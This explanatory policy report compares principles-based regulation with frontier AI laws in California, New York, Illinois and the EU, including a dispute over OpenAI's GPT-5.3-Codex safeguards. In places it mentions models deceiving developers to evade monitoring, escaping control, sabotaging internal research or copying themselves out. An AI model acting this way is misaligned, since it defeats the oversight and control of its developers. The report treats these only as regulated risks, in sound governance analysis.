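# Principles-based regulation of frontier AI and the need for interpretive guidance

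## Principles, rules and guidance

Principles-based regulation relies mainly on broadly stated legal duties, such as a duty to treat customers fairly or to keep a workplace safe, and leaves firms to work out how to meet them. British regulators of finance and workplace safety have long used it. Governments have begun to pass laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models, and these laws mostly take the same form. They require developers to manage catastrophic risks or to follow their own published safety plans, but contain little detail about what would satisfy those duties. In older fields, somebody usually writes that detail down eventually, in a code, a handbook or an official letter. Whether frontier AI laws need such a text depends partly on how rules and principles differ and how much legal force an explanation of a duty can carry.

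### Rules and principles

A rule is a legal duty stated precisely enough that people can mostly tell before they act whether they will comply. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a study of how to regulate frontier AI, uses the speed limit as an example. A driver knows in advance that the motorway limit is 70 miles per hour, and a camera can check the speed. A principle is a legal duty stated as a broad aim or standard of conduct, and applying it to a case takes judgment. A principle for driving would be to go at a reasonable speed, which leaves the driver to decide what is reasonable in rain, at night or near a school.

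Britain has a real duty of this kind. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, a person drives without due care and attention if, and only if, their driving falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. The definition doesn't list careful acts, so a court has to picture how such a driver would handle, say, the same bend in the same fog. It also considers what the accused knew and what they ought to have noticed. Parliament later changed the comparison for police drivers with prescribed training, whom courts now measure against a competent and careful constable with the same training. Courts still have to use judgment, but the more specific description makes the imaginary driver easier to picture.

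Rules and principles differ in who decides what the law requires, and when. Legislators decide the content of a rule when they draft it. With a principle, the person or firm subject to the duty interprets it first, and a regulator or court later judges that interpretation case by case. Schuett and colleagues describe the familiar consequences. Rules give more certainty and cost less to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Legislators can write a principle before anyone knows what the right conduct is, which is the main attraction in a field as unsettled as AI safety, but everyone who has to apply it faces uncertainty.

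Most duties fall between pure principles and pure rules. A frontier AI law might require that systems be safe and secure, that developers evaluate each system for dangerous capabilities before release, or that they run that evaluation according to a named protocol. Each version is narrower than the one before. The requirement to evaluate is a hybrid, since it is a rule about whether to test but close to a principle about how to test. Schuett and colleagues therefore place individual requirements on the spectrum and consider it an oversimplification to describe a whole regime as more or less specific. Requirements can also become broader or narrower over time. American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements for power plants and moved toward broader ones from the 1990s, after the detailed requirements had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and had come to look too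 burdensome.

A single law can therefore mix the two. Bectu's *Health and safety law*, a trade union's guide, describes the layers of the British system: a general duty on employers to protect people "in so far as is reasonably practicable", regulations that impose more explicit duties for particular hazards, and codes and guidance on how to comply. *The Highway Code* (2024), the official handbook for road users, combines legal requirements and advice in one text. Lines containing the words MUST or MUST NOT restate legal requirements, so disobeying them is an offence. The other lines are advice, and ignoring them is not in itself an offence.

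### Degrees of legal force

Interpretive guidance is published text that explains how an authority will interpret a duty, or how a firm can meet it, without itself creating the duty. Its force varies widely and can be judged in practice by what a firm gains by following it and risks by departing from it.

Speeches, answers to frequently asked questions and open letters have the least force. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, issues many of them. The FCA described its speeches, case studies and letters to chief executives in its former enforcement guide as non-binding illustrations of ways to comply. But its decision-makers could set a higher penalty for a breach if the FCA had already written to chief executives in that sector about the same point, and could use earlier statements to judge whether the firm could have predicted that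 its conduct fell short. The FCA replaced the guide in June 2025 (Pygott, *The new FCA Enforcement Guide*), and the FCA's *The Enforcement Guide* (2025) still has a section on such materials.

Next comes formal but non-binding guidance, which Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), publishes in large amounts. According to HSE (2024), nobody has to follow this guidance, but an employer who does will "normally" be doing enough to comply with the law, and inspectors may refer to it. The UK government's *Implementing the UK's AI regulatory principles* (2024) is a weaker example. The government of the time wrote it to help regulators apply five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and contestability. Those principles were also voluntary, so there was no new legal duty for the guidance to interpret, and a regulator could set the guidance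 aside.

The *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024*, published by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), is a comply-or-explain code. Listed companies must apply its broad Principles, and must either comply with its more detailed Provisions or explain in their annual report why they have not. One Provision recommends that a chair serve no more than nine years on the board. A company may keep its chair longer, but it has to give its reasons, describe any risks and how it will reduce them, and state when it expects to comply. The FRC reviews the quality of reports from a random sample of 100 companies, but shareholders decide whether a particular explanation is good enough. A comply-or-explain code therefore depends on readers who have the information to judge an explanation and the power to penalise a company for a weak one.

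A safe harbour is a promise that a firm which follows stated steps will count as complying. The FCA attaches one to the guidance in its Handbook, the collected text of its requirements. According to the FCA's *Reader's Guide* (2019), firms need not follow the guidance, but the FCA will treat a firm that acts on it, in the circumstances it was written for, as having complied with the underlying rule. Under the former enforcement guide, a firm that departed from guidance was not presumed to have committed a breach. This kind of safe harbour constrains the regulator more than the firm. European Union law has a related "presumption of conformity", under which authorities presume that a firm meeting a technical standard from an officially appointed body has also met the law behind the standard.

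Guidance with evidential weight can count in court even against a firm that never chose to rely on it. Under section 38 of the Road Traffic Act 1988, either side in a civil or criminal case may rely on a failure to observe the Highway Code as tending to establish or disprove liability. The court weighs that failure with the other evidence. The "evidential provisions" in the FCA Handbook work in much the same way. Each is tied to a binding rule and may state that following the provision tends to show compliance with that rule, and that departing from it tends to show a breach.

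Binding rules stand at the top, and they differ from guidance because they create duties themselves. Under most FCA rules, a financial firm that commits a breach faces enforcement action and possibly claims for damages. The boundary between rules and guidance is not always clear, however. Under section 15 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, ministers may write regulations that refer to an outside document "as revised or re-issued from time to time". If a regulation requires firms to follow such a document, whoever revises the document also changes what the law requires of them.

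### Britain's approved codes of practice

A code of practice is drawn up under a law and sets out ways to meet the law's duties. Its legal force varies from one law to another. The European Union has a code for general-purpose AI models. Britain's health and safety codes, known as Approved Codes of Practice, are optional but still have considerable legal force.

Under section 17 of the 1974 Act, failing to observe an approved code does not in itself make anyone liable to civil or criminal proceedings. But the code changes what each side has to prove if HSE or another authority prosecutes an employer for breaching a duty that the code covers. If the prosecution shows that the employer did not observe a relevant provision, the court must take the matter to which that provision relates as proved, unless it is satisfied that the employer met the duty in some other way.

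Suppose that a regulation requires employers to keep a certain machine properly maintained, and an approved code recommends monthly inspections. An employer inspects the machine only twice a year, relying instead on sensors that stop it at the first sign of wear. Without the code, the prosecution would have to prove that this was poor maintenance, probably by calling experts. With the code, it need only prove that the employer missed the monthly inspections. The employer must then call experts and persuade the court that the sensors kept the machine properly maintained. If they did, the employer has complied with the law despite departing from the code. Firms can therefore use new methods to meet the general duty, but a firm that does so has to show that its method works, and it will usually know most about that method.

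HSE's published position is that employers who follow a code will be doing enough to comply on the specific matters the code covers. For those who follow its ordinary guidance, HSE says only that they will "normally" be doing enough. The assurance about codes comes from HSE's own statement and does not appear in sections 16 and 17 of the Act, which deal with employers who depart from a code.

Codes with this kind of force must go through a formal procedure. HSE may write a code itself or approve one written by somebody else, but either way it must consult, obtain a government minister's consent, and issue a written notice naming the code, its starting date and the legal provisions it covers. Revising a code takes the same steps, and withdrawing approval takes substantially the same ones. For the Highway Code, ministers must lay most changes before both Houses of Parliament for forty days,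 and either House can block them. Section 16 imposes no comparable procedure on HSE's ordinary guidance, so that guidance is quicker to produce and easier to change.

A regulator can replace one kind of explanation of a duty with another without changing the duty itself. HASpod (2026), a trade website, reports that there are more than fifty approved codes, but that in 2013 HSE withdrew the one for the Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999 and published ordinary guidance in its place. Employers still had to obey the same regulations, but there was no longer a code that could shift the burden of proof. Many employers may not have noticed the change, since the commission that formerly oversaw HSE once acknowledged that businesses widely mistook non-mandatory guidance for binding obligations.

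### Frontier AI and its developers

The UK government's 2024 guidance defined frontier AI as models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models of the day. This definition is relative, so a model can stop qualifying because better ones appear. Legislators need a more definite threshold, and have often based it on the amount of computation used to train a model. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, as each law defines it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the best known.

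Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI its Preparedness work in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024, all before any law required them to. Such documents are now generally called frontier AI frameworks, and they set out how a developer plans to assess and reduce catastrophic risks from its models. A framework typically names the capabilities that worry the company, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and describes how the company tests for them. It sets thresholds at which stronger safeguards apply, including protection against theft of the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It may also cover who inside the company decides on a release and what outsiders can examine. California's SB 53 made it a legal duty for large developers to publish and follow such a framework.

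Anthropic took the idea of graded safety levels in its 2023 policy from the Biosafety Levels used in American laboratories, as Schuett and colleagues point out. Those laboratories work from a shared manual, published by two federal health agencies, that assigns detailed containment measures to each level, down to the placement of sinks for handwashing. Frontier AI is a younger field, and each developer writes its own levels and measures. A law that holds a developer to its framework therefore takes much of its content from the company it regulates.

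### Three questions about guidance

The most basic question is whether broad duties on frontier developers need official guidance at all. Schuett and colleagues recommend that policymakers start mostly with high-level principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor compliance, and turn the requirements into rules over time. Their recommendation explicitly assumes, among other things, that the risks are poorly understood, that regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that developers can cope with the uncertainty. They concede that anyone who rejects these assumptions might reasonably want more rules. Guidance is a possible middle course because it can narrow a duty without fixing it, but it requires regulators to write down answers that, if these assumptions hold, they may not yet have.

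Those who could write interpretive guidance include the regulator, a standards body, the industry and, one case at a time, the courts. They differ in what they know, how quickly they can revise a text, and how far their interests match the public's. The British Act allows HSE to approve codes that others have drafted, so more than one body can write guidance.

Several problems can arise once guidance exists. Guidance drift is a change in what guidance says, or in how far people treat it as binding, while the law it explains stays the same. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation shifts away from the public's interests and toward those of the regulated industry. Compliance theatre consists of procedures and documents that display compliance without reducing the risk the law is meant to address.

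## What American frontier AI laws leave open

Three American states have enacted laws on frontier AI: California in September 2025, New York in December 2025 (rewritten in March 2026) and Illinois in July 2026. The core requirement of all three is that large developers write, publish and follow their own frontier AI frameworks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that the most ambitious bills had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice had become law. Much of the meaning of these modest laws is still to be decided, and the states differ on who may decide it.

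### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places heavier duties on large frontier developers than on other frontier developers. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

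Those duties concern catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines fairly closely. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

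SB 53 is much less definite about what a developer must do about such risks. A large developer's framework has to describe how the company "approaches" ten topics. These include the thresholds, safeguards and security measures familiar from voluntary frameworks, as well as the use of outside assessors and the risks from the company's internal use of its models. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any of them. For example, it doesn't specify how many outside assessors a developer must use or what they must see. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, noted that the law lets the company choose its standards and methods and then holds the company to that choice.

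The developer may also change its framework without official approval. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer can therefore openly withdraw a commitment it finds too burdensome, and it breaks the law only if it departs from the commitment before withdrawing it.

When a frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a short transparency report, and a large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they are following their frameworks, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable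 at the time.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer itself must decide, within days, whether its own model's behavior meets that last condition.

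A large developer that breaches these duties, including the duty to follow its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalty section doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, though they must also publish transparency reports and report incidents. SB 53 also doesn't define what counts as one violation. If a developer skipped a promised test on three models over six months, a court might count one violation, three, or many more.

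### Who may define the terms

Some of the open terms in SB 53, such as "material" and "reasonable", are familiar to any court, but others are particular to AI. A developer's framework must cover reviews of risk before the company uses a model "extensively internally", but SB 53 does not define extensive use. A developer must also publish a new transparency report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a model. Its framework must describe how it decides that a modification is substantial, so the developer writes the test for when this duty applies.

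No state agency has a clear mandate to fill these gaps. The legislature dropped a rulemaking power for the attorney general from the final bill. Only the attorney general may sue for penalties, but the enacted text gives the office no power to issue regulations on what the duties mean. From January 2027, the California Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year. It must consider, among other things, whether a company could tell before training a model that the law would cover it. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass, and its mandate doesn't cover the contents of a framework.

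The Office of Emergency Services does have a small rulemaking power. It may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting that is at least as strict as California's requirements. A developer that chooses to follow the designated document counts as complying with California's incident reporting rules, but any failure to meet the federal standard breaches state law. This safe harbour covers only incident reports and depends on a suitable federal document existing. The attorney general could still publish an informal view of the other duties, much as Britain's Financial Conduct Authority does in its letters to chief executives, but SB 53 wouldn't give that view any special weight in court.

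There is a case for leaving this much open. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues on putting SB 53 into practice, describes a dilemma in which early rules may entrench ineffective policies and late ones may leave the public exposed. On their account, SB 53 lets companies design their own practices so that the state can gather evidence for later policy, while public bodies check what the companies claim. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute likewise calls mandated transparency the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But more than a year after the law passed, *Trust but Verify* still treated some basic matters as choices for California to make, including which companies the policy should cover, how detailed a framework should be, and how officials should sort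 incident reports.

### Fine-tuned and distilled models

Even the threshold of 10^26 operations, the most rule-like part of SB 53, is unclear in borderline cases. Shortly before the law took effect, Curl (2025) raised two problems with the threshold in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare.

One open question is whether a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model, training a model anyone can download a little further for a particular job, must count the computing used to train the original. For example, a laboratory might use 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train an open-weight model, and a hotel chain with $2 billion in revenue might use another 10^22 to fine-tune it to answer customers. If the two amounts count together, the hotel chain has a frontier model and must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, but if only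 its own computing counts, it has used one ten-thousandth of the threshold and has no such duty.

Curl thinks the statute seems to require the cumulative count, because it includes both the original training run and later fine-tuning. But the definition of a frontier developer supports a separate count. It requires that a person have "used", or intend to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold, and the hotel chain never used the laboratory's. Both answers have awkward results. Curl points out that a cumulative count might cover Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models extensively, while a separate count might exempt AI companies such as Cursor and Harvey even if they offered products close to the frontier. The cumulative count is also hard to calculate, since Alibaba had not disclosed how much computing went into Qwen.

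The other problem is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student can come close to the teacher's abilities with far less computing power. If the teacher's training doesn't count toward the student's total, a highly capable student may fall below the threshold. A company that trained the teacher itself would still be a frontier developer, but its framework and transparency reports would have to cover only its frontier models, and the student might not be one. A company that distilled another developer's model might escape the law altogether.

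Curl proposes counting cumulative computing but limiting the law to companies with a substantial business in developing AI, and perhaps adding the teacher model's computing to the student's. These suggestions are sensible, but Curl assumes the Department of Technology can update the definition, when it can only recommend an update. In the slow alternative Curl describes, companies guess what the law requires, prosecutors sue, courts disagree, and the law becomes somewhat clearer after years of litigation.

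### New York and Illinois

New York's original bill prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a law firm's summary. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. When she signed it, she objected that the bill's obligations were broad and "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

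The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes most of its text from California and drops the prohibition. Developers gained certainty, but partly because compliance now depends on whether they have followed their own plans rather than on whether a release is reasonably safe. The original bill also addressed the problem of distillation. It defined the practice and, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, covered some smaller models that cost at least $5 million to build. The amended definitions match California's and don't mention distillation.

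New York did keep an agency with general power to make rules, which California lacks. The RAISE Act creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, and large developers pay its running costs. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the office may issue regulations to implement the law and add reporting or publication requirements. The Act also requires a framework to describe "in detail" how a developer handles the ten topics, where California's text has only "describes". The office could presumably explain how much detail is enough. Because developers will probably use one framework for every state, its explanation could affect what Californians read too. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

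The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the main role to the state's emergency management agency. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the agency will administer the law in consultation with the attorney general, and expects further rulemaking. More importantly, the act requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year from January 2028. Neither California nor New York had such a requirement as of July 2026. New York's legislature had passed one, but it was dropped during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). In November 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed mandatory third-party oversight, as Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *Newsom pitches California AI rules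 as US template*.

Illinois's audit requirement addresses a weakness in the California and New York laws. While the Illinois bill was awaiting signature, the law firm Akerman observed that neither state had a clear way to verify that a developer was following its framework. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that the auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflict of interest, and must assess the developer's internal controls and its "substantial compliance" with the Act. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted report. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the developer must keep the audit report for the life of the model plus five years.

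An auditor who finds an ambiguous commitment in a developer's framework, however, has to decide what it means before checking whether the developer has kept it. To assess "substantial compliance", the auditor must also decide how much departure from the framework is tolerable. Auditors hired and paid by the developers will answer these questions themselves unless an official body publishes answers.

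### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

An ambiguous commitment caused a public dispute about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and carrying out long tasks on a computer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, stated that this was the first launch the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Under that framework, a model has High capability if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of important software flaws.

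OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex reached this level, but the model passed the company's thresholds on all three cybersecurity evaluations. In one of them, a set of attacks on simulated networks, it succeeded in 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI could not rule the capability out, so it treated the model as High and added safeguards against misuse by customers.

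The dispute was about a different set of safeguards, meant to protect against the model itself. A model with strong hacking skills might, if its aims were bad enough, sabotage research inside the company or copy itself elsewhere. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework required special safeguards against such behaviour for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI said the wording "could give the impression" that safeguards were necessary for any internal deployment of a model with High cyber capability, regardless of its long-range autonomy, which is the ability to work independently over extended periods.

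The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, read the framework that way. GPT-5.3-Codex had been classed as High, and OpenAI did not appear to have put the required safeguards in place before deployment, so the group argued that the company had violated its framework and therefore SB 53.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it believed the model lacked. In the system card, it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had only recently noticed this. It promised to state its intended meaning more explicitly in future versions. A spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53.

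Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Encode had a stake in the matter as one of the three sponsors of SB 53, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. The Midas Project added that if the text was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

OpenAI's reading also left open whether the model had long-range autonomy, which was hard to test. The company acknowledged that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for this capability and had relied on substitutes, such as a public test of command-line tasks. It told Nolan that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. Some evidence in the system card pointed the other way. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance on the simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the Center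 for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, had seen the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. Neither observation shows that the model could carry out a secret plan inside OpenAI. But the company treated similar doubts inconsistently: it applied the safeguards when it could not rule out High cyber capability, but accepted weaker evidence and did without them when it lacked a good test for autonomy. A regulator could have issued guidance on which approach a developer should take when its tests are inconclusive.

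OpenAI could not easily argue that it had met the stricter reading anyway. It was already monitoring its staff's use of the model, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged that such monitoring would not be adequate protection for a formal report on internal deployment risks.

Whether OpenAI had broken the law could depend on how a court read its framework. The good-faith exception in SB 53 would protect OpenAI's statements that it was complying if it sincerely and reasonably believed them. The duty to follow the framework has no such exception, so a court that preferred the Midas Project's reading could find a violation even if OpenAI had been sincere. SB 53 contains no instructions on how to interpret a framework. A court would have to decide whether to give weight to what the company privately intended, what an ordinary reader would understand, or the company's having chosen the words.

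Only California's attorney general can bring such a case. A representative told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not comment on, confirm or deny any investigation. Such silence is normal for a prosecutor, but it meant that the office did not tell other developers with similar wording in their frameworks which reading was right.

OpenAI wrote the commitment, discovered that it was ambiguous, announced what it had meant, and judged that its own model fell outside it. It published this interpretation in the document that accompanied the model's release. Under SB 53 a developer can reinterpret its framework without anything like the consultation and ministerial consent needed to change an approved code in Britain. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, complained that the law requires very little, since a company need only pick its own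 safety plan, be honest about it and follow it. Even so, the plan became binding once OpenAI published it, and outsiders could hold the company to the text, although they could not get an authoritative answer about what it required.

### Federal control of model releases

The federal government went further in 2026 but published less. In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 article in Lawfare. On June 12 the Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. The administration also asked OpenAI to temporarily hold back GPT-5.6,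 according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favours federal legislation.

ARI's separate blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, described the administration as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Groups with quite different politics have objected to the arrangement. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) calls for mandatory vetting of models and criticises the present system as ad hoc. Sexton argues that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for systematic assessments and that the White House has the final word. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) opposes federal approval of models and expects officials to use such a power to punish companies they dislike.

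SB 53 at least gives developers a public text, and a judge would eventually settle disputes over what it means. A company that has to satisfy unpublished criteria can only ask officials what they want, and its competitors can't learn from the answer. Some secrecy may be justified, because detailed criteria for a dangerous capability could reveal what the government knows about a weapon or a software flaw. But that doesn't justify hiding who makes the decision, how long it may take, or how a company can contest it. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration was still declining to disclose how its framework worked.

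## The European Union's duties and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets out broad duties for developers of the most powerful models in a few lines. It also provides for a code of practice that supplies the detail until technical standards exist. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these duties and helps to interpret them, so a developer in Europe can ask it about a disputed requirement.

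### The duties in the AI Act

The heaviest duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* describes systemic risk as arising from the capabilities of the most advanced models and having a significant impact on the EU market, either because of a model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. California's definition of catastrophic risk is instead based on deaths, injuries and financial losses.

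The Act is clearer about which models the duties cover. The law firm Steptoe explains that the Act presumes a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations in total, and that the Commission can also designate models. This threshold is a tenth of California's, and the Act has no revenue test.

In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines that cover who counts as a "provider", the Act's term for a company that develops a model and puts it on the market. They address the fine-tuning problem that California has left open. As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The hotel chain in the earlier example used 10^22 operations to adapt a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 to train, so the threshold is 4,000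 times what it used. The guidelines supply a substitute figure for companies that can't find out or estimate how much computing the original took.

Article 55, whose text appears in RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, places four duties on providers of these models:

- They must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour.
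- They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks from the model's development, release or use.
- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
- They must give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate protection against cyberattack and theft.

Article 55 says how a provider can show that it complies, but doesn't specify how far it has to reduce a risk or what protection is adequate. Until the EU has a harmonised technical standard, which would bring the presumption of conformity described earlier, a provider may rely on a code of practice. A provider that uses neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission, according to *Article 55* on the website euaiact.com.

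Article 56 made the AI Office responsible for getting a code written. As enacted in 2024, it set a deadline of May 2, 2025, and allowed the Commission to impose its own common rules if no adequate code was ready by August. That gave companies a reason to cooperate, since they would have had less influence over the Commission's rules. The code came out on July 10, about ten weeks late and three weeks before the duties began to apply.

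### From the statute to a developer's documents

Independent experts wrote the code, while companies and campaign groups lobbied over the drafts. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are meant for all providers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, is for the few companies subject to Article 55. In that chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) turn the article's four duties into ten commitments, each divided into measures. Most of the chapter concerns the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which the Act states in a single sentence. One of the vice-chairs, Markus Anderljung, also co-wrote *From Principles to Rules*.

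A company that signs the code must first write a Safety and Security Framework, the code's version of a frontier AI framework. According to the law firm Kennedys, the framework should cover all the models the company is developing, selling or using. The company sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of adopting it.

Next, the company must identify the risks of a particular model. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others, partly by studying past incidents and near misses. For each risk, it gathers evidence, including evaluations that are at least state of the art, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model as well, although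 the code allows exceptions, for instance if the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. It must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests. It may go ahead with development or release only if it judges the risks acceptable, but the code doesn't specify where the tiers should lie or how much risk is acceptable.

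Suppose two companies have equally capable models. The first sets its highest tier for cyberattacks at a model that can break into a well-defended company without human help, and the second sets it at a model that can find serious flaws in widely used software. Both tiers are measurable, but a model could reach the second tier without reaching the first. Both companies could be following the code's required procedure, although only the second would call for stronger safeguards.

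The main check on this discretion is that each company must defend its choice in writing. By the time it releases the model, it must give the AI Office a Model Report that describes the tests, the remaining risks and the safeguards. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it immediately sends an interim version with the reasons for its decision. It must normally update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

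The AI Office therefore receives the argument for a release as well as the results of the tests. Under California's SB 53, a developer publishes a summary of its assessments, but no official receives a full justification that they could question. The code gives a regulator much less help in judging whether the justification is good enough, because two experts could read the same Model Report and disagree about whether the safety margin is wide enough.

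The code explains the statute, but its requirements for a company's internal organisation have already needed their own explanation. Under Commitment 8, a company must assign four kinds of responsibility: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that the management works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) addresses how companies should interpret this commitment. It analyses the wording, context and purpose of the measures, much as a lawyer would analyse a statute, compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries, and offers a detailed checklist.

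### Legal effect and signatories

The European Commission and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. The Commission has also said that it will focus on whether signatories keep to the code, and that signatories will benefit from "increased trust".

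Under the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so it falls short of a safe harbour. The Commission's guidelines set out how the Commission reads the Act and intends to enforce it, but they do not bind anyone else. The Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on what the Act means and can cancel or reduce a fine. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), an article for Lawfare, describes the code and guidelines together as the most authoritative reading available until a court rules.

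A company that refuses to sign the code must still meet every duty in Article 55. It has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate, and officials who have endorsed the code will probably compare those methods with it. In Britain, statute puts similar pressure on employers who depart from approved codes, but in the EU the pressure comes from the regulator, and a court would be free to ignore the code.

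Keeping to the code can also affect the size of a fine. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Act requires it to take commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount. The fine must be for breaching the Act, and a company that breaks a commitment in the code has not necessarily done so.

The Commission lists 21 companies as signatories of the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two leading Chinese developers of open-weight models, are not on the list. Signatories also have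 a continuing say in how the code is interpreted, through a taskforce that the AI Office chairs to promote consistent application.

### Enforcement since August 2026

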